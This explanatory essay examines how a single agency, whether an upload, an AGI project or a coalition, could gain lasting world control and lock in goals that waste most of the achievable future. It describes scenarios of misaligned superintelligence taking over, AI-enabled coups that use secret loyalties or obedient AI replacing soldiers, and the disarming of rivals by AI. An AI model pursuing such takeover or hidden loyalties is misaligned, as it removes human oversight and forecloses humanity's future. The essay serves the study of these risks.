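# Lock-in under a suboptimal singleton, and how far it would fall short of the best achievable future

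## The scenario and the argument behind it

Lock-in under a suboptimal singleton is a possible long-run future in which one agency gains control of the world early, keeps it more or less for ever, and pursues goals that yield only a small part of the value civilisation could have achieved. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Lock-in is an event that greatly narrows the range of likely long-run outcomes. This scenario is studied as an existential risk, alongside nuclear war and engineered plagues, although it need not kill anyone. Civilisation could survive, spread into space and master every important technology, yet permanently lose the chance of a better future.

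The discussion starts from a case that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described in two short paragraphs.

### One upload takes over

He supposes that uploads arrive before human-level artificial intelligence. An upload is a mind transferred from a biological brain to a computer, which emulates the computations the neurons used to perform. A successful transfer would preserve the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. The future ruler of the world in this scenario therefore starts out as a human being, with human loyalties and dislikes.

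An upload, a mind running on a computer, is much easier to improve than a biological brain. One can run it faster, give it more computing power or streamline its architecture. Past a certain level, the upload may be able to work out further improvements itself, and each smarter version would be better at designing the next. If this process speeds up suddenly, one upload could reach superhuman intelligence while everyone else stays near human level. Bostrom thinks this lead in intelligence may well bring a matching lead in power, since the upload could rapidly invent new technologies or perfect designs for nanotechnology, the engineering of molecular-scale machines. If it is also determined to keep others from uploading, it might succeed. The world may then reflect the preferences of one egoistic mind, and may well contain only a tiny part of what would have been possible and desirable. In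 the worst case, he adds, it would be "worse than worthless".

He calls this being a transcending upload, meaning an upload that has become superintelligent through enhancement. An earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, the last of which a would-be ruler would need for handling people. Companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but they do not qualify because they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The definition covers any kind of hardware and includes minds without consciousness. A superintelligence could therefore, in principle, run the world without experiencing anything, whereas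 a successful upload would at least start out conscious.

Bostrom qualifies nearly every step in the scenario with an "if" or a "may". He does not argue in those two paragraphs that the runaway would be sudden, or that a very clever program could gain control of factories and armies. He also assumes the program's egoism without arguing for it. He describes a possible route to a bad outcome, and the case is interesting because of the kind of bad outcome it is.

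### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In the 2002 paper, an existential risk is one where an adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Such an outcome, if it happens, is an existential catastrophe. Extinction is the obvious example, but far from the only one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, describes an existential catastrophe that humans survive. A misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with ours) would take over and create a future of almost no value, but conserve *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas.

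Permanence is central to this definition. Bostrom says that a Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade would be extremely horrible but would not count as an existential disaster, because humanity could eventually recover. The same regime would count if it never ended, because the whole future would be lost.

He sorts existential risks into four classes: bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a bang, intelligent life goes extinct fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, by which he means a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater capacities and much longer lives than people have now. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity comes about, but it is an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually and irrevocably evolves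 until the things we value have vanished or survive only in minuscule amounts.

The upload's takeover is a shriek. It is not a crunch, because posthumanity is reached, even if only by the upload. One agent's choice at the outset narrows what the future can contain, whereas in a whimper the narrowing would come from a long process of selection that nobody chose.

Bostrom puts two other cases in the same class. In one, a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given. This case doesn't assume that uploads come first or that the ruler began as a human, so the ruler's goals could be stranger than any person's. In the other, an intolerant world government, perhaps with mistaken religious or ethical convictions, becomes stable and decides to realise only a very small part of the good things a posthuman world could contain. A small group could set up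 such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. The posthuman world might then reflect the idiosyncratic values of the machine's owners or designers.

Which class a scenario falls into depends on its details. If a superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills everyone, Bostrom classes the result as a bang. A world government that used surveillance or mind control to stop technological progress permanently would produce a crunch, and he cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as the familiar example. A government would produce a shriek only if it allowed the technology to develop and then wasted its potential.

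He listed the cases within each class in rough order of probability, so in 2002 he considered the transcending upload more likely than either the flawed superintelligence or the repressive regime. He gave no figure for any of them, saying only that the shrieks "appear to have substantial probability". His only figure was for existential disasters of all kinds combined. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance below 25%, and he called this a subjective opinion.

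Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* changed the scheme to sort outcomes by their relation to technological maturity, the state in which civilisation has developed essentially all important technologies. Humanity may die out before reaching maturity, stagnate short of it, or reach it in good order and ruin its prospects afterwards. In the remaining category, "flawed realization", humanity reaches technological maturity but in a dismal and irremediable way. A ruler who squanders the future belongs in this category. The new name suits the case better than "shriek", which suggests agony, because a flawed realization could be quite pleasant to live in.

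### What counts as a singleton

In all three of the shrieks, one agent ends up on top and nobody can remove it. The term for this arrangement, "singleton", appears in an appendix to the 2002 paper, and *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006), a short note written in 2005, defines it properly. A singleton is a world order with a single agency at the top, whose powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

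Whether something counts as a singleton depends on who else is within reach. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed, or if an alien civilisation were close enough to interfere. Many singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

Very different world orders meet the definition. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten or thwart, or a transcending upload that achieved world domination. Bostrom also includes cases with no ruler in the ordinary sense. If all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, those values and everyone who held them would together form an agency in his broad sense.

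His last example is a self-enforcing moral code, such as one that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents have adopted it and can monitor and enforce compliance, holdouts do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it is also prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world, the result is a singleton, even without a ruler or a seat of government.

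A singleton need not be uniform or tyrannical. It could contain a wide variety of independent agents with disparate goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does. If it were a superintelligent machine, it might act only to guarantee security or some other background condition, so lightly that its subjects would hardly notice it in daily life. Bostrom warns against picturing every singleton as a large human bureaucracy, rigid and eager to expand its own powers. Some might be like that, but others might deliberately increase their internal diversity if that served their goals.

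The term "singleton" describes only who could overrule whom in a world order. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A suboptimal singleton is one whose future is worth much less than the best achievable one, though it need not be worse than extinction. The egoistic upload is an extreme example. A mild and popular world government could also be suboptimal if it permanently ruled out most of what would have made the future valuable.

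### The argument in four premises

Stripped of uploads, the worry comes down to four premises:

1. One agency could gain lasting supremacy early.
2. That agency could keep its goals fixed for a very long time.
3. Those goals would not lead to a near-best future, meaning one worth at least 90% of the best that humanity could feasibly reach.
4. A future that misses the best goals is worth far less than the best.

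The conclusion is that, under such a ruler, civilisation would lose most of the value it could have achieved.

The first two premises concern what could happen, so the argument describes a danger and is not a forecast. A forecast would require multiplying the probabilities of the steps, and the product shrinks quickly. If each step has a 70% chance given the steps before it, the probability of the whole chain is about 24%. The steps are not independent, however, because a technology that lifts one agency above all the others may also keep it there.

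Bostrom bases the case for early supremacy on a decisive lead. An agency that makes a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology could use its superiority to stop others from catching up, above all in the technologies that its security depends on. He also thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating life will eventually form a singleton. This opinion gives only limited support to the case for early supremacy, because he gives no date and includes singletons of every kind, even ones that form slowly and by broad consent as people tire of arms races.

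The same note mentions surveillance and mind control as ways a singleton might prevent internal challenges forever. Those tools would not stop a ruler from changing its own mind, or its successors from gradually coming to want something else. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) address this problem in *AGI and Lock-In*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed specification of values perfectly and to build institutions that would pursue those values for millions of years, plausibly trillions. Their claim is about technical feasibility, so someone would still have to want to do this and succeed. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists AGI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power and the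 first immortal beings among the developments that could have extremely persistent effects. Its author is "not very confident" that such events will occur, but thinks them likely enough to be worth steering.

Nothing so far implies that the goals would be bad. Bostrom gets that result by stipulating that his upload is an egoist. More generally, *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that the world of a permanent dictator could be anywhere from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted. Even if superhuman intelligence and unlimited time let the dictator find out what is really valuable, the article argues, the dictator might not care. It adds that if knowledge of the good tends to change what people want, a dictator attached to its present preferences has a reason never to acquire that knowledge.

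Even a ruler with the wrong goals would do limited damage if most decent futures were about equally good. A world could miss the 90% threshold for a near-best future and still be worth 85% of the best, which few people would call a catastrophe. The argument therefore needs a separate premise about the size of the loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defend something close to it in *No Easy Eutopia*. They imagine a future with a hundred billion people alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one, with war gone and nature restored. Then they look for ways in which this world might still fall far short of the best. For instance, if civilisation never left the solar system, it could have less than a billionth of the value of a flourishing galaxy. Or its inhabitants might treat digital minds as property. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a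 narrow range of futures achieves most of what is achievable, though they concede that this does not seem intuitively obvious to them.

They compare the task to sailing for an uninhabited island. Whether the ship arrives depends on how large and near the island is and on how well the crew navigates. The premise about the size of the loss corresponds to the island being small, and the premise about goals to the ship being on the wrong heading. A singleton with locked-in goals makes arrival harder still, because there is only one ship and its rudder is fixed.

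### Desirable by whose lights?

Bostrom cautioned that we cannot tell which futures are shrieks unless we know what is desirable, because desirability is part of the definition. He thought that some scenarios would qualify under most reasonable interpretations, and he evidently meant the three above. But he also noted that many people very much want not to die. If a posthuman future is desirable largely because people alive today get to take part in it, then even a perfectly smooth transition would be a shriek if it took eighty years. Almost everyone now living would miss it, barring a breakthrough in life extension or the widespread freezing of the dead for later revival. On that view, a hasty ruler who brought the present population along might do better than a free and careful civilisation that came too late for them. Bostrom called the underlying question a profound problem about value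 and declined to resolve it.

The caveat affects the last two premises. Whether a ruler's goals are far from the best, and how much is lost if they are, both depend on what is actually good. To defend the argument without settling that question, one must show that the loss is large on most plausible answers.

Bostrom's categories require a drastic loss of potential, with only an extremely narrow band of it surviving. A singleton that secured 40% of the achievable value would therefore probably not count as a "shriek", even though, by the argument's own measure, it would have lost 60% of that value.

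Saying that a singleton loses most of the achievable value compares it with the best future, which may not be an option. A decision-maker needs to compare the singleton with whatever would happen without it. *Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates the difference with an example in which advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If the future without the government is worth 1 if humanity survives and 0 if it does not, going without the government has an expected value of 0.99 and forming it has a value of 0.95, so forming it is a mistake. If the extinction risk were 10%, the expected value of going without the government would fall to 0.90, and forming it, still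 worth 0.95, would be the better choice.

Bostrom saw both sides of this from the start. The appendix to the 2002 paper mentions a "singleton" as a possible remedy. He was worried about a "whimper" in which competition among posthuman agents gradually eliminates those who spend resources on anything unproductive, including play, and he suggested that only a world with one independent agent at the top might be able to prevent it.

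## How one upload or AI could come to rule

Rulers have always depended on other people. A dictator needs officers to pass on orders, soldiers to carry them out and clerks to collect taxes, and any of them may refuse. Anyone who assumes that one agency could gain lasting supremacy early therefore has to explain how it could do without reluctant helpers, as well as how it could get ahead of its rivals. Uploading would let a ruler copy loyal people, and advanced AI would let it replace human helpers.

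### Copies of one trusted mind

Bostrom's transcending upload wins by becoming cleverer than everyone else. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes a route that requires no superhuman intelligence. It could work with emulations about as intelligent as the people they came from, because they are software that an owner can copy, store and delete.

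Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims, usually by being deleted. For example, a group could save a copy of a worker when she is rested and interested in the job. Whenever a short task came in, the group would start a fresh copy from that file and delete it once the task was done, which would free the computer for the next copy. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The group could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Members of a superorganism would consent to this, whereas a worker who cared mainly about her own survival would try to escape.

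The same tools produce loyalty. Every copy of a saved file starts with the original's motives, so the owner can test some copies with staged temptations, question them exhaustively and inspect their software, then staff its offices only from a file that passed. It can replace working copies with fresh ones before experience changes their motives. Shulman imagines billions of such copies filling an army, a civil service and a police force, with perhaps one copy watching each of the other residents. He notes that such a government could enforce a liberal democratic constitution as thoroughly as it could a permanent tyranny.

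Some people might agree to this. A 2009 survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard deletion, with last night's copy carrying on, as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for a country. The scheme also needs very few volunteers, since copies of one willing mind could fill a great many posts.

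Bostrom's villain is a poor candidate, however, because he is an egoist. Finnveden and colleagues note that human goals are partly about oneself, so copies of one brain could come into conflict, each pursuing its own happiness. Shulman partly answers this by arguing that if A creates B and C and cares equally about both, A does best if B and C also care equally about each other. Even someone who cares only about her own future selves therefore has a reason to retrain them to care about one another. The egoist could perhaps make his successors less selfish than himself, but Bostrom's scenario leaves out this step, and the egoist's opponents could use the time it takes.

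Shulman's argument that good workers could come to rule the world relies on competition. Employers who can copy skilled workers will keep doing so until wages fall to the cost of running one more copy. At that point, even a modest advantage in productivity lets one lineage of copies outbid the others for computers. A government could forbid such copying, but economies run by emulations might double every few weeks or less, so a country that banned it would soon fall far behind one that allowed it. The leading country might then be able to disarm the rest.

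A superorganism might also be more willing to fight. Shulman supposes that two powers could each destroy the other with a first strike, but that retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Ordinary people would hold back because each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could restore its lost members from saved files once it had built new hardware, so deterrence would fail. One weakness in the example is that the spoils of war are supposed to pay for the new hardware, but the first strike would have completely destroyed the country they would come from.

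### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson, an economist who has written about emulations since 1994, replied to Shulman in a 2011 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepts that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, and that copies of one highly trained worker would find it somewhat easier to agree. But he doubts that this would lead to coordination on the scale of a world. He observes that winners in nature and business often enforce shared values on a small scale, but much less on a large one. For example, the parts of a brain are more united than the members of a species, and a firm is more united than a nation.

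He suspects that Shulman thinks of values as a small file that takes almost no effort to install in every part of a large system. Values may instead be tangled up with everything else a mind knows. Copies that adapt to different work would then drift apart, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of effort. Frequent resets prevent the drift, but they also erase what each copy has learned. There may be no easy way to merge many specialists into one mind with all their skills, and the mind that does best on average may be much worse at each task than the best specialist in it.

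Hanson also thinks that people already have easier ways to get most of the gains. Strangers with quite different values cooperate through property, contracts and trade. An emulation could agree, before its owner creates it, to start with certain resources and to end its life when it can no longer pay its way. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) accordingly describes a crowded economy in which many groups of emulations compete. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he compared the disruption to the Industrial Revolution, but a disruption that large need not leave a single ruler.

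His objections are strongest against the claim that superorganisms would win an open market, where a group that stops innovating loses customers. They matter less once a group has won, because a ruler without competitors can tolerate slow innovation, and a police force of identical officers only needs to be good at policing. The disagreement is therefore about whether a superorganism could get far enough ahead while it still had to compete. The appeal to contracts also works only if someone enforces them. Nobody reliably enforces contracts between countries, and the war Shulman describes is between countries.

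### How close brain emulation is

In Bostrom's scenario, the upload takes over before human-level AI exists. Finnveden and colleagues expected newly designed AGI to come first, with emulations plausibly soon afterwards. Recent work on brains gives good reason to think they are right about the order.

In March 2026, however, the start-up Eon Systems claimed that it had uploaded a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company connected a model of over 125,000 neurons to a virtual body. The virtual fly walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, separates what scientists had measured from what they assumed. Their map shows which neurons touch and how many times, but not how strong the signal is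 at each contact or how the contact changes with learning. The modellers therefore used the number of contacts as a measure of strength and gave every neuron the same firing threshold.

When researchers switch on the sugar-sensing neurons in the fly model, activity spreads to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. They tested the model's predictions about the neurons in between on living flies, and some were correct and others were wrong. But a future ruler who uploads himself needs his memories, loyalties and ability to learn to survive the transfer, and the fly model offers no evidence that they would.

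Eon plans to emulate a mouse, whose brain has 70 million neurons, within two years. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, by Maximilian Schons, who led a large review of the field in 2025, gives several reasons to doubt such a schedule. The best single-cell recordings cover about 2% of a mouse's neurons, and reliable recording of its whole brain may not come until late this century, if at all. Mapping the wiring costs more than $1,000 per neuron in mice, so mapping a whole mouse brain would cost over $70 billion at that rate. Researchers have run a basic model on the scale of a human brain on about 14,000 graphics processors, but it ran 120 times slower than real time.

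Maps of small brains keep improving. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported one of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. The review *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away".

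AI could shorten that wait but probably not eliminate it. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimates that even if AGI arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would take at least six months and more realistically over a year. Someone would still have to test the whole procedure on mice, then preserve, slice, stain and image a human brain. The memo also stresses that most existing models freeze the connections between neurons. An emulation with frozen connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories or plan a takeover.

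Hardware is a further obstacle. The memo estimates that running one person in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It expects the world to have 100 million such chips by the end of 2027. At 20,000 chips per person, those could run 5,000 people if they were used for nothing else. A billion copies of a loyal police officer would need 200,000 times as much hardware. An AI model wrote most of the appendix behind the chip estimate, so the estimate is a rough guide at best, but a tenfold error in either direction would hardly matter here. Early uploads might also be unable to think fast or modify themselves, the two abilities that *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* cites when it warns that an uploaded human would be extremely powerful.

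The first human upload will therefore probably wake up in a world that already has AGI, and its prospects will depend on who controls that AGI. Shulman's argument fits this world better than Bostrom's scenario does, because AI systems are also software, which an owner can copy, test and reset without scanning a brain. Finnveden and colleagues think designing a mind from scratch should eventually give more control over its goals than copying a human mind, with its selfishness and changes of heart.

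### From faster research to a decisive lead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the kind of lead that the AI route requires a "decisive strategic advantage". This is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An actor can have such an advantage without using it.

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, outline how the first project to build AGI might come to rule. They assume the project can make its AI do what the project wants. The AI then takes over AI research, and each improved version speeds up the next. If this intelligence explosion goes far enough, the project gets superintelligence before anyone else. It might then automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very rapidly and disarm the other military powers without bloodshed. It could also stop other projects by sabotage, persuasion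 or force. MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative and describe the note as unfinished.

How far a leading project pulls ahead of its rival depends on whether research speeds up or slows down. Suppose that two projects follow the same path, one always six months behind the other, and that the first doubling of capability takes a year. If every doubling takes a year, the leader stays about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the leader is nearly 9 times as capable after four and a half years and about 74 times as capable four months later. (Infinitely many doublings would then fit into five years, so some physical limit must end the trend before that.) If each doubling takes 25% longer than the one before, the leader is only about 1.2 times as capable after five years.

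So a short lead might be decisive if research kept accelerating or held a steady but very fast pace. Otherwise, it might mean very little. With a doubling every two weeks, a six-month lead amounts to 13 doublings, a gap of about 8,000 to one.

Rivals could narrow the leader's lead without doing any research themselves. They might steal its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, or hire its staff. The leader might even publish the weights itself. And if the leader still needs chips from other countries, it can't ignore those countries, however fast its software improves. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore make the outcome depend on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how far it can proceed without outsiders. They say that nobody yet knows any of these, and that the evidence can't rule out high values for all three. This is enough to take the danger seriously, but not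 to estimate how likely a lead is to become decisive.

Even an overwhelming advantage need not lead to world rule. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to impose a world government. Bostrom discusses this case in *Superintelligence* and suggests that an AI might be less reluctant. Human leaders dislike staking everything on a single gamble, and human organisations have trouble acting as one. An AI made of obedient copies might have neither problem. But even a willing AI would have to find and neutralise every weapon that could do it serious harm, and a rival who saw the attempt coming might strike first.

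### People who control the AI

If the AI does what its developers want, power goes to the people who instruct it. MacAskill and Hadshar expect a project's governing board to have final authority by default, including the power to change any constitution it gives the AI. In a private company, that authority could pass to the chief executive, who might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it.

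They still think a company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government in practice, if not in law. The company's own government can monitor it and use police or soldiers to take it over. No one has that power over a government project, though other countries could threaten war or withhold essential chipmaking equipment until they got access to the AI. Such threats would probably be less effective against a coalition of governments, because it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential enemies outside.

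*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize a country, even an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. An insider could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army later adopts. The people who run a leading AI project could keep its best models for themselves, which would give them better strategists, hackers and weapons designers than their opponents. All three methods reduce the number of people who have to cooperate for a coup to succeed, so fewer people could stop one.

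A successful coup gives the plotters control of one country. To form a singleton, they also need that country to have a decisive lead over all the others, or to gain one later. But they don't have to build a world power from nothing, because they can seize one that already has an army and is at the front of AI research.

MacAskill and Hadshar propose to lower this risk by sharing control of the project among several countries. In a deliberately simple model, each leader has a 20% chance of trying to make the project autocratic, and the attempt succeeds only if all the leaders join in. With one leader the risk is 20%, and with four it is 0.16%. The 0.16% figure assumes that the leaders decide independently, but allied countries share crises and ideologies. A leader who controls the data centres may also not need the other three to join in.

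AI and the people who control it are both more likely to rule early on than an upload, because both routes require AGI but not a scanned brain. Which of them would rule depends mainly on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. If alignment remains unsolved as AI grows more capable, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, and they think this is more likely than a return to business as usual.

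### Rule by agreement

A singleton could also form without a conqueror. Bostrom notes that people have organised themselves in ever larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. If this trend continues far enough, it ends with a single unit. He adds that the two most ambitious attempts at limited world government, the League of Nations and the United Nations, each followed a world war, so another catastrophe might speed up the trend. Neither body has become a singleton, and we cannot infer from the trend whether the last merger will happen.

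States have failed to reach such agreements in the past partly because they can't trust each other to keep them. Shulman suggests that two superorganisms might solve this by each contributing copies to joint inspection teams, which run inside a program whose code both sides can read. The inspectors may send only short, public messages, so they can't smuggle out secrets, and any of them can report a violation. Regular resets erase whatever else they have learned, so each country can let them in without helping its rival plan an attack. If more superorganisms joined, the same arrangement could cover the world. Their motive would be to escape a competition in which everyone had to make risky changes to their own minds or fail.

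Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for AI, in which countries that disagree about a great deal could jointly design a system that embodies a compromise and give it enough military power to enforce the deal on all of them. The proposal depends on each side being able to check that the system has the goals they agreed on. Developers today can't fully do that even for systems they built themselves.

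If a government-led project will evolve into a world government anyway, MacAskill and Hadshar would prefer a coalition of democracies to run it. They want each member's share of the vote fixed in advance, because AGI would make very rapid population growth possible, and under one person, one vote, the country that multiplied its digital citizens fastest could seize control. They would also set a date for renegotiating the arrangement and promise outsiders large benefits and respect for their sovereignty. Without such promises, the prospect of a world government might provoke the thefts and military strikes that the coalition hoped to avoid.

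### Why power might stay divided

Bostrom thinks that surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI would help a singleton to form, but that cryptography might hinder one that relied on strong central control. He also allows that people may decide a singleton's disadvantages outweigh its benefits and successfully resist it. They could break up or block any agency that grew too strong, as competition authorities do with monopolies. One reader replying to MacAskill and Hadshar proposed training AI across many small computers with many owners, so that no government or company would hold all of it, but conceded that this might not be possible now.

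A stable singleton needs to form only once, so resistance to it has to succeed every time. Finnveden and colleagues argue more generally that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one eventually. If that chance is one in a thousand, a divided world has about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000.

But a singleton is only one of the stable states. If many independent groups sent out space colonies in different directions, the distances could make global coordination permanently impossible, which Finnveden and colleagues count as lock-in too. The argument also doesn't cover when a singleton would form, whereas the premise requires one to form early.

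### From a lead to lasting supremacy

The best-developed account of how a ruler could stay in power, by Finnveden and colleagues, assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance and any number of loyal AI systems. They argue that nobody on Earth could then overthrow it. It would not depend on human soldiers or workers, so a mutiny or a general strike could not bring it down, and its spare copies would survive any local attack. It would mainly have to keep others from building rival military power and from leaving for parts of space it did not control. It might also have to suppress some ideas.

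They also consider assigning one AI watcher to every human being. They estimate that renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, the watchers would cost nearly $90,000 per person per year, or some $700 trillion for eight billion people, which is several times the output of the world economy. Computing would have to become around a hundred times cheaper to lower the total to $7 trillion. They think AGI could lower the price and raise the world's wealth enough to make this affordable, and they doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch everyone so closely. But cost could matter a good deal in the first years of a new regime, when its rivals would still have their own armies and laboratories.

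A project that is a year ahead in AI has none of this yet. Within that year, it must disarm its rivals, or at least keep them from catching up, without provoking a war it would lose. Otherwise its lead will be temporary, like those of many companies and empires before it. A project that succeeds doesn't need a plan for the next million years. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant actor could first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to secure the next few hundred years.

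## What lock-in is and how a ruler could keep its goals

A ruler who has disarmed every rival may still not get the future it wants. It could change its mind, leave power to successors who disagree, or depend on AI systems that gradually interpret their orders differently. Emperors have declared laws eternal that their grandchildren then repealed. Anyone who thinks a singleton could keep its goals for millions of years has to explain what it means for a goal to be locked in and how the singleton would prevent such changes.

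### Four definitions of lock-in

The most natural definition of lock-in comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that it happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues object that this depends on who is trying to change them. A dictator might be able to free everyone tomorrow with a single order, but never do it. The subjects can't change this regime but the dictator easily can, so whether it is locked in under Ord's definition depends on whose abilities count. That is even harder to decide when AI systems run the regime, because a machine designed to dislike a certain change may be fully able to make it but have no prospect of ever wanting to.

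In *Value lock-in notes* (2021), the physicist Jess Riedel avoids this problem by asking only whether values change. If an AGI forms a singleton and its values stay the same, those values are locked in, and the lock-in is global if it covers all life that originated on Earth. An AGI that rules like the dictator therefore counts, whatever it has the power to do. But the definition is narrow. Suppose, for example, two parties alternate in government forever, each repealing the other's laws, and no third party ever takes power. No single agency has stable values there, so Riedel's definition doesn't apply, although the inhabitants have no more hope of a different society than the dictator's subjects do. Ord's definition could apply, but only if the key aspect is the alternation and not the laws.

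Riedel later joined Finnveden and Shulman in a broader definition, based on what an observer could predict. Under this definition, an important feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial chance afterwards. Nothing has to stay constant, so the two alternating parties qualify, and so does human extinction. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. This observer knows far more than we do, but still treats the weather and the genes of future people as random.

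Finnveden and colleagues worry most about global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Such a state counts as lock-in if it lasts for millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the future is, even if it isn't permanent.

The predictive definition would count a society as locked in even if it had argued about ethics for ten thousand years, reached a settled view and would still listen to a new argument. The range of likely outcomes has narrowed, just as it has for a society stuck with a tyrant's first guess. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Ord's definition handles the case better, since this society could change course as soon as it found a reason to. The predictive definition excludes it only if every careful society would have reached the same view,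 because an observer would then have expected that view all along and there would have been no uncertainty to remove.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill prefers the title's term to "lock-in", which he finds awkward because it suggests a state nobody could leave, though in some of the central cases rulers could leave but never do. He looks for effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change how good we should expect the distant future to be. The dictator's rule meets these conditions if someone better or worse could easily have won. The alternation of parties meets them if it was an accident of history and affects how well things go. The reflective society's view meets them only if a different starting point would have led to a different view.

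MacAskill's term, predictable path-dependence, also covers events that don't fix any particular institution. For example, whether the United States or China comes to dominate after superintelligence may affect the value of the far future, even if the winner's system of government later changes dramatically. He thinks lock-in, as Finnveden and colleagues define it, is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp line between the two. Riedel's narrow definition is enough if a ruler keeps exactly the same goals. The broader definitions matter if the ruler's goals vary within a small range, or if power passes to successors who share most of those goals.

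### A mind in place of a constitution

A ruler that wants to lock in its goals has to record them, and writing is a poor way to do so. The Bible is still influential, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it about moral dilemmas that a new technology has created. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing goals in whole minds, which can answer questions. The mind could be an emulation of the founder, or a newly designed AI that had a huge amount of data about the founders and had spent a long time asking them how to interpret their wishes in many unusual cases.

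An institution could lock in almost any goal. It might make sure that people always decide things democratically, enforce a ban on certain weapons, or require reverence for a particular religion. Some goals can't be locked in consistently, such as opposition to lock-in itself.

Forethought's essay describes a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it, gives the AGI control of the police and the army, and stores copies of the AGI in several places. The working systems will change as they learn, so the power occasionally reloads the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

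All of this assumes that someone can give an AI the intended goal. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of the alignment problem. AI at about human level would be enough, so nobody would have to align a superintelligence. The aligned systems could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban the unaligned ones that would otherwise outcompete them. The AI's goals could even differ somewhat from the founders'. A founder might prefer a single imperfect handover, to an AI that mostly agrees with him, to thousands of imperfect handovers from parents to children.

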